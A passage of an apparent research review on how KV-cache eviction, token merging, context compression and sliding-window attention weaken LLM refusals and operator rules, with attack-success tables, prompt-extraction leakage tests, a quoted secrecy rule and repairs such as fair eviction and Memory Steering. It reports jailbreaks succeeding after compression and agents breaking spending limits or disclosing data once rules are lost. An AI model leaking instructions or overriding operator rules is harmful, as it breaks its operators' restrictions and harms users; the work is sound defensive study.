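| Penalty λ | Attack success | LongBench average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (FastKV) | 68% | 47.64 |
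| 0.3 | 34% | 47.55 |
| 1 | 15% | 47.48 |
| 3 | 13–17% | 47.21 |
| 10 | 13% | 46.57 |
| 30 | 13–17% | 45.61 |
| 100 | 55% | 44.81 |
| 300 | 78% | 43.68 |

They highlight λ = 10, where attack success is lowest and the LongBench average is 1.07 points below FastKV's. But on 104 prompts, the difference between 15% and 13% is about two prompts, and λ = 1 lowers the LongBench average by only 0.16 points. Scores on some individual tasks drop by more than the average. At λ = 10, the score on 2WikiMQA, which asks questions that combine facts from several articles, fell from 46.48 to 42.45.

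Attack success rises again at high penalty strengths. Ni and Lao attribute this to the penalty pushing out the content of the prompt, so that the model falls back on stock safety text. If so, the rise may not be dangerous, because stock safety text is harmless and counts as a successful attack only when it lacks a listed refusal phrase. Under this keyword scoring, low success rates are more informative than high ones, because garbled text would rarely contain an explicit refusal phrase. At λ = 10, about 87% of replies contained one.

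These refusals are hard to reconcile with refusal-evidence dilution. AnchorKV lowers the scores of tokens that look harmful, so it should delete more of the evidence that supposedly triggers refusal, and by Ni and Lao's own account, attack success should have risen. Perhaps the penalty mostly removes the attacker's added text, which may also score as harmful. Ni and Lao checked the anchor only on averages over whole prompts, so they can't say which words it penalizes. Alternatively, the tokens in the window may already hold enough information by layer 15 to support a refusal, even if other tokens are deleted. The most worrying possibility is that the model now refuses almost anything. The same kind of attack succeeded 29.9% of the time with the full cache, and AnchorKV pushes the success rate well below that.

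With the published defaults and 25% retention, the second safeguard would cancel the penalty. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens with a window of 8, FastKV selects 242 tokens by score, while the safeguard exempts the top 298. All 242 are therefore exempt, and the penalty cannot change which tokens are kept, whatever its strength. It can matter only when the scheme keeps more than about 30% of tokens. Since attack success and LongBench scores both changed with λ, Ni and Lao must have used a higher retention rate, a smaller exempt share, or code that differs from the formula. Anyone who wants to use AnchorKV at 25% retention would have to find out which of these explains the results.

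Ni and Lao acknowledge that they built and tested the anchor on the same kind of prompts, and they suggest testing it next on HarmBench or JailbreakBench. The harmless counterparts from DeepSeek-V3 would be an equally useful test. They already exist and closely resemble harmful requests, so counting how many the model refuses at λ = 1 and λ = 10 would show whether AnchorKV restores the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones or only makes it refuse more.

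## Dropping cached tokens: the operator's instructions

Safety training changes a model's weights, which eviction doesn't affect. An operator's own rules are more exposed because at run time they exist only as cached tokens. A company might use the system prompt, the text that comes before every conversation, to tell its assistant to keep certain information confidential or never to send email outside the firm. In the keyword study by Chen, Zhou and colleagues, the model still refused harmful requests after eviction had removed nearly all of its system message, and also when it had no system message at all. Training can't provide the same backup for rules specific to one company.

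### Why operators compress system prompts

System prompts are long, and many requests share the same one. According to *Rethinking KV Cache Eviction for Agentic LLM Serving* (2026), all requests to one agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) carry identical system prompts and tool definitions. The server can compute the cache for this text once and reuse it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cache takes up 128 KiB per token, so a 2,000-token prompt takes up 250 MiB. Compressing this cache once saves memory and time in all later conversations, but any damage also carries over to all of them.

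In that paper, as in much serving software, "eviction" has a different meaning. The server drops cached text to make room and recomputes it when a request needs it again, so the model loses nothing.

Compressing a system prompt in advance also differs from the SnapKV tests described so far because it happens before the user's request arrives. SnapKV's observation window then covers the end of the system prompt instead of the user's question, so its scores can't reflect what the user will ask. The model also processes the request with the reduced cache, so the loss can affect even the first token of the reply.

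### A rule, a task and a request to reveal both

The most detailed test of this kind is in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, a paper from the University of California, Los Angeles. The paper compresses system prompts for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B with five eviction schemes: StreamingLLM, SnapKV, H2O, TOVA and K-Norm. TOVA keeps the tokens that receive the most attention from the last token of the prompt. K-Norm uses only the keys and deletes those with the greatest length as vectors, because long keys tend to attract little attention.

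Each system prompt combined a task instruction with a 56-word secrecy rule. The task instruction came from a version of IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as answering in a given language or using a certain keyword. Under the secrecy rule, the model had to answer any question about its instructions only with "I can't assist with that request", and otherwise help customers normally.

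The researchers then sent two kinds of request. One asked for the task, and a program checked whether the answer met the requirements. The other asked the model to repeat all its previous instructions, and the researchers measured leakage with ROUGE-L recall:

leakage = words of the instruction that reappear in the same order / all words of the instruction

If the task instruction has 20 words and the reply contains 15 of them in order, even with other words in between, leakage is 0.75. For Llama, a second language model also graded how much each reply revealed, which can catch paraphrases that word matching misses.

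The study describes compression by the share of entries deleted, so a compression ratio of 0.7 corresponds to a retention rate of 30%.

### How one rule disappears while another survives

The paper shows task accuracy, leakage and the share of tokens kept only as curves, without exact values. When the secrecy rule came before the task, the model generally still did the task well even at very high compression ratios. Leakage was minimal at low ratios and then rose, very sharply with StreamingLLM. It fell again at the highest ratios because the cache held too little of the instructions for the model to repeat them. An operator who tested only an extreme setting could mistake the reduced leakage for obedience to the rule.

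The schemes had kept far more of the task than of the rule. The researchers call this eviction bias, and it was strongest in StreamingLLM and SnapKV, the two schemes most likely to leak the prompt. They suggest that these two favour the later instruction because StreamingLLM's window of recent tokens and SnapKV's observation window both sit at the end of the prompt. They think H2O's bias comes from averaging the attention that each token receives from all later ones. Tokens mostly attend to their neighbours, so the many distant tokens that follow an early token lower its average.

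To see how large the bias can be, suppose a system prompt contains a 100-token rule and a 100-token task, and the cache can hold only 100 of those 200 tokens. The first row of the table assumes that 70 of the 100 highest-scoring tokens belong to the task. The StreamingLLM rows follow from its design, which keeps the first 4 tokens and the last 96.

| How the scheme fills the cache | Rule tokens kept | Task tokens kept |
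|---|---|---|
| Highest scores overall | 30 | 70 |
| StreamingLLM, rule first | 4 | 96 |
| StreamingLLM, task first | 96 | 4 |
| Even split | 50 | 50 |

The retention rate is 50% in every row, even where the rule is almost gone.

The order of the instructions also mattered. When the researchers put the task first and the rule last, task accuracy fell quickly. The rule kept more of its tokens than when it came first, though a smaller share than the task had kept when it came last. (One sentence in the conference version states the opposite, but it contradicts the paper's own appendix and is probably a slip.) Moving a safety rule to the end of the system prompt may therefore protect it but make the model follow the instructions before it less reliably.

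Two schemes behaved differently. TOVA tended to keep more of the rule whichever instruction came first, and the researchers speculate that this is because commands attract attention. K-Norm came closest to keeping equal shares of both instructions, but that doesn't help much if the scheme deletes the words that carry the meaning. Models using it still followed instructions poorly and leaked a lot.

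Some instructions are also harder to preserve than others. In a separate test with StreamingLLM, the researchers ranked types of instruction by accuracy and checked how much compression changed the ranking. The ranking changed even when a prompt contained only one instruction, so competition between instructions can't be the only cause. When a prompt contained several, the ranking began to change at milder compression, which is consistent with competition adding to the damage.

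### From a secrecy rule to safety rules

Eviction schemes select tokens by position, attention or key length, so a safety rule in the same place would be about as likely to be evicted as the secrecy rule. The effect of losing a rule depends on how the model behaves without it. Models usually repeat text when a user asks them to, and the secrecy rule has to override that tendency. A written rule against helping with weapons mostly duplicates what the model learned in training, so losing it may change little.

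*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured this difference in agents, though the rules were lost from a summary rather than a cache. Agent software often replaces the older part of a long conversation with a short summary (compaction). With the rules in full view, none of the seven models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, broke any. After compaction, they broke the rules in 30% of trials. The violation rate rose by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, and by 6 points for rules against actions that models often refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number.

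Chen also argues that summarizing a rule can be worse than never stating it. DeepSeek-V4 broke the rules in 16 of 27 trials (59%) after compaction, compared with 10 of 27 (37%) when it was never given them, but this difference could easily be chance. Across all seven models, the violation rate was lower after compaction than the 47% recorded when no rule had been given.

The leakage test is a reasonable model of what eviction can do to the operator's own restrictions. It is much weaker evidence about refusals that come from training, because none of its requests was harmful. The secrecy rule was also fragile even with a full cache. On longer prompts from LongBench, its original wording failed to prevent leakage, and the researchers had to use a much more forceful one. Eviction then had an effect similar to the one in the main test in prompts of 1,000 to 2,000 words, but in prompts of 3,000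 to 4,000 words the model leaked its instructions before any compression. A rule that the model follows more reliably with a full cache might also survive more eviction, but the researchers didn't test that.

### Whitelisting and fair eviction

*The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* proposes two fixes that need no training or extra cache memory. One, whitelisting, forces the compression scheme to keep certain tokens and reduces the budget for the rest by the same number. The researchers protected 13 words of the secrecy rule, from the order not to disclose anything to the end of the prescribed reply. If the rule came first in the example above and such a phrase were 25 tokens long, StreamingLLM would keep 29 rule tokens (4 initial and 25 protected) and 71 task tokens, instead of 4 and 96.

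The 13 words leave out the condition that the user must have asked about the instructions. On their own, they would be an instruction to refuse every request. The paper reports little loss of task accuracy, so the model doesn't seem to have interpreted them that way, but anyone who whitelists a phrase should check for over-refusal.

Fair eviction gives each instruction a share of the cache in proportion to its length. If the prompt has n tokens and the cache has room for b, an instruction of n_X tokens keeps

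b_X = b × n_X / n,

rounded to a whole number. In the example this is 100 × 100/200 = 50 tokens for each instruction. The scheme then applies its usual method within each instruction separately.

To compare the repairs, the researchers combined both measures into one score:

improvement = ½ × (gain in task accuracy) + ½ × (reduction in leakage of the task instruction)

Both measures run from 0 to 1. The table gives the average improvement at compression ratios from 0.4 to 0.7.

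| Scheme | Whitelisting, Llama | Whitelisting, Qwen | Fair eviction, Llama | Fair eviction, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | 0.196 | 0.169 | 0.220 | 0.183 |
| SnapKV | 0.051 | 0.124 | 0.047 | 0.048 |
| TOVA | 0.028 | 0.070 | 0.025 | 0.016 |
| H2O | 0.020 | 0.114 | 0.006 | 0.020 |
| K-Norm | 0.001 | 0.082 | 0.024 | 0.014 |

An improvement of 0.220 could mean that leakage fell by 0.44 while accuracy stayed the same. StreamingLLM gained the most by far, which makes sense because it had a strong bias to correct. All 20 averages are positive, but 5 are smaller than the margins the paper gives for them. When the researchers included milder compression, from a ratio of 0.1 upwards, fair eviction made K-Norm slightly worse on Qwen (−0.007).

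Leakage also falls when the model can no longer recall the task instruction, which weakens the score. Fair eviction gives that instruction less cache space whenever the ordinary scheme favoured it, so some of the reduction in leakage may come from lost recall instead of obedience. The accuracy term should catch severe losses, but it may miss cases where the model can still follow the instruction without being able to reproduce its exact words.

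Fair eviction also changes how SnapKV, H2O and TOVA score tokens, since it counts only attention from within the same instruction. Their gains may come partly from the new scores. StreamingLLM doesn't use scores and K-Norm's stay the same, so their gains must come from dividing the cache differently.

The researchers also tried intermediate settings between ordinary and fair eviction. At each of ten compression ratios, they counted a setting as optimal if no other had both lower leakage and higher accuracy. With StreamingLLM, when the rule came first, ordinary eviction was optimal at 2 ratios and fair eviction at 7. When the rule came last, the counts were 7 and 8, so fair eviction had little room to improve on ordinary eviction.

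Both repairs add little running time. In a test with H2O, whitelisting slowed the compression step more than fair eviction did, but only by milliseconds, and a server compresses a system prompt only once. Writing speed stayed within 7%. Preparation takes more effort, because someone has to choose the words to whitelist or mark where each instruction begins and ends, although the researchers suggest that a language model could do this. Whitelisting also stops working when the protected words no longer fit into the cache, which happened in their test above a ratio of 0.7.

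Fair eviction treats all instructions as equally important, which is a poor fit for safety rules because they are often short. At a compression ratio of 0.9, a 50-token safety rule would keep only 5 tokens. Exempting the whole rule from eviction would be safer, and keeping 100 tokens in full takes only 12.5 MiB on Llama-3.1-8B.

### Agents and long conversations

Agents accumulate long contexts and often work under written restrictions, but developers usually test eviction schemes on task success. *CONF-KV* (2026), for example, reports that its scheme preserves web agents' success on the VisualWebArena benchmark. An agent can complete a task while breaking a rule, so this result doesn't show whether agents still follow their restrictions.

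Matam and Kim (2026), in *MemDecay*, come closer to testing this. In their scheme, the agent software labels each part of the context as system prompt, plan, user message, tool output and so on. The scheme never deletes the system prompt, a form of protection they call pinning. Every other token gets a score,

score = b × e^(−λΔt) + α × a,

where b is the starting priority for that part of the context, λ is how quickly the priority fades, Δt is the time since the model last paid real attention to the token, a is the attention it has received recently, and α sets how much that attention counts.

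The tests of MemDecay used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and simulated agent sessions of about 450 and 1,700 tokens. The models had to answer questions about facts planted in the context. With pinning, they recalled facts from the system prompt as well as they did with a full cache. No other scheme preserved more than 13 of 24 facts, and those that kept only recent tokens failed completely in the longer sessions. Outside the system prompt, a scheme based on accumulated attention, like H2O, did better than MemDecay. An operator might therefore do best to pin the rules and use accumulated attention to choose which other tokens to keep. But the test measured recall of facts, and a model that can recall a rule doesn't necessarily follow it.

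Pinning individual words may also be difficult because serving software stores the cache in pages of several tokens. Matam and Kim used pages of 16 tokens and deleted whole pages. In the short sessions, 35% of pages spanned a boundary between two parts of the context, compared with 17% in the long ones. To protect a phrase, a server that deletes whole pages has to keep every page that contains any part of it.

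Where a rule appears in the conversation matters for agents as well. When Chen put company rules in the system message, which the agent software didn't summarize, compaction caused no additional violations. When the same rules came from a user message, the agent's stored memory or a tool's output, violations rose by 50, 45 and 33 points, respectively. The usual cache eviction schemes treat all tokens alike, so they don't spare the system message unless the operator pins it. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) warns that agents whose restrictions get lost in a summary may use tools without authorization or disclose information the user wanted to withhold.

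Reinserting the rules after every summary added about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero in all seven of Chen's models. Repeating a rule near the end of the context might also help against cache eviction, because StreamingLLM, SnapKV and H2O all tend to keep recent text.

A pinned rule can still lose influence in a very long session. *PACE* (2026) points out that each cached key includes the token's original position in the text. As the session continues, the newest request gets further from a rule at the beginning, even if the scheme has deleted most of the tokens between them. PACE renumbers the remaining tokens to keep this distance below a fixed limit.

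## Merging tokens and compressing context into vectors

*ResKV* points out that merging, unlike eviction, alters the cache entries that stay. In one jailbreak test, merging weakened refusal more than eviction did. Llama 2 resisted every prompt with its full cache but answered up to a third of them with a merged one. Another method compresses the user's request into a few learned vectors before the model reads it, and this lowered refusal rates in all four models tested.

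### How CAM merges values

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024), in *CaM*, introduced cache merging (CAM), which *KeepKV* (2025) credits as the first method to merge evicted values into other entries. CAM doesn't choose which tokens to evict. It runs on top of a scheme such as StreamingLLM or H2O, takes the value vector Vᵢ of a token that the scheme is about to delete, and adds it in equal shares to the values of m recent tokens:

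new Vₖ = Vₖ + Vᵢ/m, for each recent token k

The deleted token's key disappears. Its value still reaches later tokens, but with the average attention weight of the m recent tokens instead of its own weight. If Aᵢ is the weight that the deleted token would have received and Ā is that average, then

- eviction leaves an error of −Aᵢ × Vᵢ
- merging leaves an error of (Ā − Aᵢ) × Vᵢ

Merging therefore causes a smaller error than eviction only if Ā is below 2Aᵢ. For example, when Aᵢ = 0.01, merging halves the error if Ā = 0.015 but quadruples it if Ā = 0.05.

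To avoid the second case, CAM merges each token with a probability equal to the token's accumulated attention divided by the average for the recent tokens, up to a maximum of 1. In the second example this would be about 20%, so 80% of the time CAM would discard the token without merging it. On the original LLaMA-7B with 20% of the cache, StreamingLLM alone scored 49.5% on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. CAM raised the score to 54.6%, but merging every token lowered it to 48.1%.

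The formulas treat one deleted token at a time and ignore the softmax, which redistributes the deleted token's weight among the others. They also don't show how merged values accumulate. If CAM merged 1,000 tokens into the same 100 recent ones, each recent token would hold the equivalent of ten other tokens' value vectors in addition to its own. *GRKV* (2026) describes a similar problem, over-merging, in methods that match evicted tokens to nearby retained ones. When these methods keep tokens in contiguous groups, fewer retained tokens take part in the merging, so each of those absorbs more.

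### In-context attacks on Llama 2 and Vicuna

Ma and colleagues tested CAM on the same four models as SnapKV and KVQuant, with the same 50 harmful requests and the same judge. The table gives the percentage success rate of the in-context attack, which shows the model examples of compliance.

| Cache entries | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 0 | 50 | 80 | 0 |
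| CAM, 128 | 20 | 52 | 84 | 2 |
| CAM, 256 | 24 | 74 | 88 | 4 |
| CAM, 512 | 34 | 72 | 84 | 2 |
| CAM, 768 | 20 | 66 | 80 | 2 |
| CAM, 896 | 28 | 72 | 86 | 4 |
| CAM, 1,024 | 20 | 70 | 84 | 2 |

With 512 cache entries, the attack succeeded on 17 of 50 prompts against Llama 2, up from none with the full cache. Against Vicuna, which is built on Llama 2, successes rose from 25 to 36. Results for Mistral and Qwen2.5 changed no more than they did with SnapKV, although the attack's success rate against Mistral had little room to rise.

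Chance can't explain the result for Llama 2. Even in its smallest rise, ten prompts changed outcome, all in the same direction (p = 0.002, McNemar's test). The size of the effect is less certain. The 34% is the highest of six results that average 24%, and with a sample of 50, the true rate at that setting could be anywhere from about 22% to 48%. The results also show no trend with cache size. CAM has the most tokens to merge when the cache is smallest, yet Llama 2's result with 128 entries is among its lowest.

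CAM made other attacks on the same models less successful. The Caesar cipher's success rate fell from 42% to between 2% and 4% on Llama 2, and from 82% to between 2% and 14% on Vicuna. Damage to the cache might stop cipher attacks because the model has to decode them, but help in-context attacks because the model only has to continue a pattern.

### Tracing the failure to the first two layers

Ma and colleagues then switched merging on in selected layers of Llama 2. The attack succeeded 6% of the time with merging only in layer 0 and 34% of the time with merging in layers 0 and 1, which equals the worst result for CAM as a whole. Layer 1 merged far fewer tokens than layer 0, so they conclude that layer 0 distorts the text and layer 1 amplifies the distortion.

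This is the best causal evidence in the study because it changes where merging happens in a single model. It also helps to separate merging from deletion, which the comparison with SnapKV can't do if the two methods delete different tokens. But 6% is only three prompts, too few to show that layer 0 has an effect alone. Ma and colleagues don't report testing layer 1 by itself, though that layer might account for most of the 34%. They also don't report merging in every layer except the first two, which would show whether sparing those layers prevents the failure.

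Ma and colleagues also measured what changes inside the model. In the early layers of Llama 2, CAM merges many tokens into a few, while in Mistral it merges more selectively. Attention entropy, a measure of how widely a head spreads its attention across tokens, falls in Llama 2's early layers and rises in its later ones. These changes reach about 3 units in Llama 2 but only about 0.1 in Mistral. The researchers think that the early heads concentrate on the enlarged merged values and that many later heads then stop working properly, which they call functional head collapse.

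The activations also move away from the refusal direction. With CAM, the activations for harmful requests inside an in-context attack overlap with those for harmless requests along that direction. This shift is consistent with a loss of refusal, but a badly damaged model might lose many other distinctions too. To show that the shift causes the harmful answers, the researchers would have to push the activations back along the refusal direction and check whether the refusals returned.

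Where CAM puts the merged values may also affect refusals. It adds them to the most recent tokens, which include the template tokens at the end of a chat prompt. Zhao and colleagues found the decision to refuse in these template tokens. Nobody has tested whether keeping merged values out of those few tokens would protect refusal.

### Safe-CAM

Safe-CAM, the repair that Ma and colleagues propose, reduces the chance of merging in any head that has already merged many tokens:

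new probability = CAM's probability / (1 + η × past merges in this head)

Safe-CAM uses η = 0.1. After 10 merges, the probability of merging another token is half of CAM's, and after 90 it is a tenth. If CAM would merge all of 1,000 evicted tokens, a head under Safe-CAM would merge only about 130 of them, and by the end its chance of another merge would be about 7%. Tokens it doesn't merge are lost, as in ordinary eviction.

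Ma and colleagues report that Safe-CAM brought the attack success rate on Llama 2 back to 0%, but the table they cite for this contains only scores on ordinary tasks. Zero successes in 50 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to 6%. They give no attack results for Safe-CAM on Vicuna, the other model that CAM made clearly more vulnerable.

Safe-CAM may work because it merges so few tokens. SnapKV, which only deletes tokens, also left Llama 2 at 0% for every cache size. Justifying Safe-CAM over plain eviction would require deleting the same tokens without merging any, then comparing the two methods on both attacks and ordinary tasks. Bouyahiaoui and colleagues note that most merging methods apply one rule to all evicted tokens, so Safe-CAM and their own method, in which merging is decided token by token, are unusual in leaving some evicted tokens unmerged.

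### Llama 2 lost more than its refusals

The next table gives scores on three LongBench tasks with 1,024 cache entries. Qasper consists of questions about scientific papers, HotpotQA of questions that draw on several documents, and GovReport of government reports to summarize.

| Model | Cache | Qasper | HotpotQA | GovReport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Full | 20.18 | 31.25 | 25.39 |
| Llama 2 | CAM | 0.88 | 2.00 | 3.39 |
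| Llama 2 | Safe-CAM | 18.92 | 26.23 | 19.88 |
| Vicuna | Full | 25.61 | 29.87 | 27.25 |
| Vicuna | CAM | 23.80 | 24.78 | 21.76 |
| Vicuna | Safe-CAM | 24.13 | 25.80 | 23.50 |
| Mistral | Full | 33.06 | 43.02 | 32.96 |
| Mistral | CAM | 27.33 | 34.83 | 24.33 |
| Mistral | Safe-CAM | 27.51 | 37.01 | 25.44 |

With CAM, Llama 2 could hardly do any of these tasks, so its lost refusals look like part of a general breakdown. Any ordinary quality check would have caught the problem. But the harmful answers were probably not all nonsense, because an answer counted as harmful only if the judge scored it 10 out of 10. Merging may have damaged the attack prompts less than the LongBench documents, which are usually longer and so have more tokens to merge.

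The breakdown is suspicious because two other studies of CAM found nothing like Llama 2's near-zero scores. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, CAM improved on plain eviction for the original LLaMA-7B, even with 20% of the cache. Agrawal and Mayer tested a different implementation on Llama-3.1-8B, and the model's Qasper score rose slightly, from 45.76 to 47.32. That version compresses the cache only while the model writes, and Qasper answers are short, so the cache shrank by a factor of only about 1.2. On summaries of news articles, the score fell by about 35%. The cause of the breakdown could be the model, but it could also be a fault in the software that Ma and colleagues used, in which case the 34% would be weak evidence about merging in general.

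Vicuna is the more worrying case for an operator. CAM lowered its three task scores moderately, by 7%, 17% and 20%, while attack success at the same cache size rose from 50% to 70%. Mistral's scores fell by similar or larger amounts with almost no change in attack success, so a moderate loss of quality doesn't reliably predict a loss of refusals.

### Replacing the request with learned vectors

Context compression works on the input instead of an existing cache. A separate network, the encoder, turns a text into a short series of vectors, which the language model reads in place of the text. Operators normally compress long documents this way and leave the user's question as ordinary text. In *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, Nguyen and Lin (2026) describe a stress test in which they compressed the whole request, so the model had only the vectors to work from.

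Nguyen and Lin used two encoders. The In-Context Autoencoder (ICAE) produces a fixed number of vectors, and ARC-Encoder produces a number that depends on the length of the text. The ARC encoders had been trained for base models, so Nguyen and Lin first adapted them to the chat models with 500 more training steps on ordinary instructions and dialogue. They used another language model, Gemma 3 27B, to classify each reply as a refusal or not. Their own test set had 156 harmful and 156 safe prompts. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the models refused before and after compression.

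| Model | Encoder | Own prompts | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | ICAE | 62.8 → 10.9 | 62.7 → 20.4 | 57.5 → 16.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | ICAE | 97.4 → 85.9 | 99.6 → 91.0 | 99.0 → 77.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ARC | 96.2 → 36.5 | 93.5 → 70.2 | 84.0 → 47.5 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | ARC | 20.5 → 9.0 | 42.9 → 31.5 | 28.5 → 23.5 |

Refusal fell in all 12 comparisons, but the size of the drop varied widely. The models still refused almost no safe prompts (3.2% for Llama 2 with ICAE and none in the other cases).

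Nguyen and Lin say that the encoders reconstruct the text with high fidelity, but they report no measure of it. This matters because a model that misread a harmful request might answer a different question, and the judge, following its instructions, would count that as a lost refusal. At least some of the losses are real, since the paper prints two replies to compressed requests, one about killing and one about blackmail, and both answer the request.

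They blame the encoder's training, which rewards vectors from which a model can reconstruct the text but doesn't reward keeping the features that trigger a refusal. But safety training taught the models to refuse requests written as ordinary tokens, so any unfamiliar form of input might weaken refusal, however the encoder was trained. Training an encoder on refusals as well would help decide between these explanations. *SecurityLingua* (2025) shows that a compressor's aim can matter. It shortens the text of a prompt to expose the intention behind a jailbreak, and its developers found that this worked as a defence.

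### The refusal signal after compression

Nguyen and Lin trained a linear classifier at each layer of the two ICAE models, but not the other models, to predict refusal from the activation at the last token of an uncompressed prompt. They used each classifier's weights as a refusal direction and measured how far the activations for compressed prompts extended along it. Harmful requests that the models normally refused had strongly positive values in every layer. After compression, the values turned negative and looked much like those for requests that the models answer.

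The result fits Mistral, which lost most of its refusals, but not Llama 2. Llama 2's refusal signal also collapsed, yet it still refused 86% of the compressed harmful prompts. Either refusal in Llama 2 doesn't depend on this direction, or a direction learned from ordinary text no longer measures refusal well when the input consists of vectors. Unlike Arditi and colleagues, Nguyen and Lin didn't test whether changing the activations along their direction changes refusal.

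### Memory Steering

Their repair, Memory Steering, edits the compressed vectors once, before the model starts to write. To find the edit, they encoded each training prompt twice, once as written and once with an added remark that it violates the AI's safety guidelines. The average difference between the two versions gives a shift Δₖ for each position k. A small classifier then estimates the probability pₖ that the vector mₖ encodes unsafe intent, and the new vector is

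mₖ + α × pₖ × Δₖ

where α sets the strength. With α = 1, a vector that the classifier rates at 0.9 gets 90% of the shift, and one rated at 0.02 gets 2%.

| Refusal of harmful requests (%) | Mistral v0.2, AdvBench | Mistral v0.2, HarmBench | Llama 2, AdvBench | Llama 2, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 62.7 | 57.5 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| Compressed | 20.4 | 16.5 | 91.0 | 77.0 |
| Steered, α = 1 | 67.3 | 39.5 | 99.6 | 94.0 |
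| Steered, α = 2 | 81.2 | 57.5 | 100.0 | 97.5 |

No single steering strength restored the original behaviour. At α = 2, Mistral refused HarmBench prompts at the same rate as it had without compression, but refused far more AdvBench prompts. Refusals of safe prompts stayed near zero at every strength, whereas steering without the classifier caused a lot of over-refusal, especially in Llama 2. The safe prompts came from the same collection as the classifier's training data, so harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as those in XSTest, would be a harder test. Gemma rated most steered replies to safe prompts as good as unsteered ones, but both came from compressed input, so this comparison doesn't measure how much compression itself lowers quality.

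The classifier's success also supports the claim that the request's meaning survived. It restored refusals of harmful prompts while preventing steering on safe ones, which would hardly have been possible unless the vectors still carried information about harm. Keeping that information was evidently not enough to preserve refusal. Zhao and colleagues found a similar separation between harmfulness and refusal in models that read ordinary text.

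Memory Steering needs a fixed number of vectors, so it can't restore refusals under ARC-Encoder, which removed most of Llama 3.1's refusals on Nguyen and Lin's own prompts. An operator who has the original text can screen it before compression or leave the user's request uncompressed. Leaving the request uncompressed wouldn't protect against harmful instructions inside a compressed document, a case Nguyen and Lin didn't test.

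## Sliding-window and sparse attention

With a sliding window or sparse attention, a model attends to only part of the earlier text at each step, so its reply may not account for a safety rule or the harmful part of a request. Nobody appears to have published a test of refusals or jailbreaks for either method. The closest results are for caches that keep only the first and most recent tokens, and include the finding that StreamingLLM tends to leak an operator's instructions. The other evidence is indirect and consists of tests of what information models lose on ordinary tasks, a formula for the error in one attention head, and experiments on the heads that matter for refusal.

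### How far a window reaches

With a window of W tokens, each token attends to itself and the W − 1 tokens before it. By the second layer, those tokens already carry information from their own windows, so the reach grows by about one window per layer. Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026), in *Sliding-Window Beats Linear Attention*, give the theoretical reach as

number of layers × window size.

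For a model with 32 layers and a window of 4,096 tokens, this is 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 tokens.

The usable reach is much shorter. Old information has to pass from token to token, and each relay mixes it with other information in a weighted average. If each relay preserved 10% of a signal, only 0.1% would remain after three. *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the practical reach at about 1.5 windows, or 6,144 tokens in this example. The paper didn't measure this figure but took it from a 2025 blog post by Guangxuan Xiao, the lead author of StreamingLLM.

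One of their own tests, however, supports the same conclusion. They had a model write up to 16,384 tokens with a window of 2,048 and the prompt always in view, then recalculated the probabilities of the last 2,048 tokens from only part of the text. The probabilities clearly differed from the originals when they supplied just those 2,048 tokens. With 8,192 tokens, the match was about as good as with all 16,384, so text more than three windows back had almost no effect.

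Training a model with windows from the start doesn't remove the limit. In *Short window attention enables long-term memorization*, Cabannes, Beck and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model with 24 layers of 128-token windows. Its theoretical reach was 3,072 tokens. It averaged 39.6 on short tasks, close to the 41.6 of a full-attention model of the same size, but it was poor at finding facts in long texts.

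### When the system prompt leaves the window

Suppose a system prompt takes up the first 500 tokens of a conversation and the window is 4,096 tokens. The token at position 4,097 can't attend to the first token of the system prompt, and the token at position 4,596 can't attend to any of it. Information from the system prompt can reach later tokens only indirectly, through the tokens in between. If the usable reach is 1.5 windows, this indirect influence would mostly be gone by about position 6,650.

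The user's request can also leave the window. If a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning about a short request, both the rules and the request are outside the window when it starts its final answer. It has to rely on what it recently wrote about them.

The effect on the first reply depends on when the window is applied. If it is active during prefill and a long document separates the system prompt from the request, the model may choose its first word without attending directly to the rules in the system prompt. *SWAA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes StreamingLLM as restricting only the cache used during generation, so the model can first process the whole prompt with full attention.

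Yu and colleagues also point out that a window makes no difference to a text that fits inside it. A refusal test made up of short AdvBench requests would therefore give the same result with a 4,096-token window as with full attention, even if the model behaved badly in long conversations.

Sliding windows might also block some attacks. Many-shot jailbreaks fill a long prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. If each example takes 100 tokens, a window of 4,096 tokens holds only about 40 of them. The same window might also exclude the system prompt, so the net effect could be more refusals or fewer.

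### Attention sinks

The softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to 100%, even when nothing in the text is relevant to that head. Models learn to put the surplus attention on the first few tokens, which are called attention sinks. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) cites a measurement in which the first token received 47% of the attention. If a window dropped that token, the weights of all the others would grow by a factor of 1/0.53, or about 1.9.

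Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues describe the result as a catastrophic loss of quality. Software can largely prevent it by keeping the first four tokens in view, but in a chat those tokens are usually formatting markers or the opening words, so keeping them doesn't preserve the system prompt. A model can therefore keep these attention sinks and write fluently after losing every rule in the system prompt.

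Developers can also change the model so that it depends less on its first tokens. In the same 2026 paper, a learned gate on the attention output reduced the first token's share of attention from 47% to under 5%. Such a model might work better with a sliding window, but the gate wouldn't restore access to text outside the window.

### What models forget on ordinary tasks

Yu and colleagues applied sliding windows to models trained with full attention and tested them on LongMemEval, a set of questions about earlier chats. The 500 prompts averaged 24,000 tokens. The table shows the percentage of questions that Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, answered correctly with a window of about 2,000 tokens. The second column shows its scores after fine-tuning on long documents with the window in place.

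| Attention | Original weights | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 73.0 | 74.6 |
| Window in every layer | 3.2 | 18.8 |
| Window in every layer, but only during prefill | 11.8 | 57.9 |
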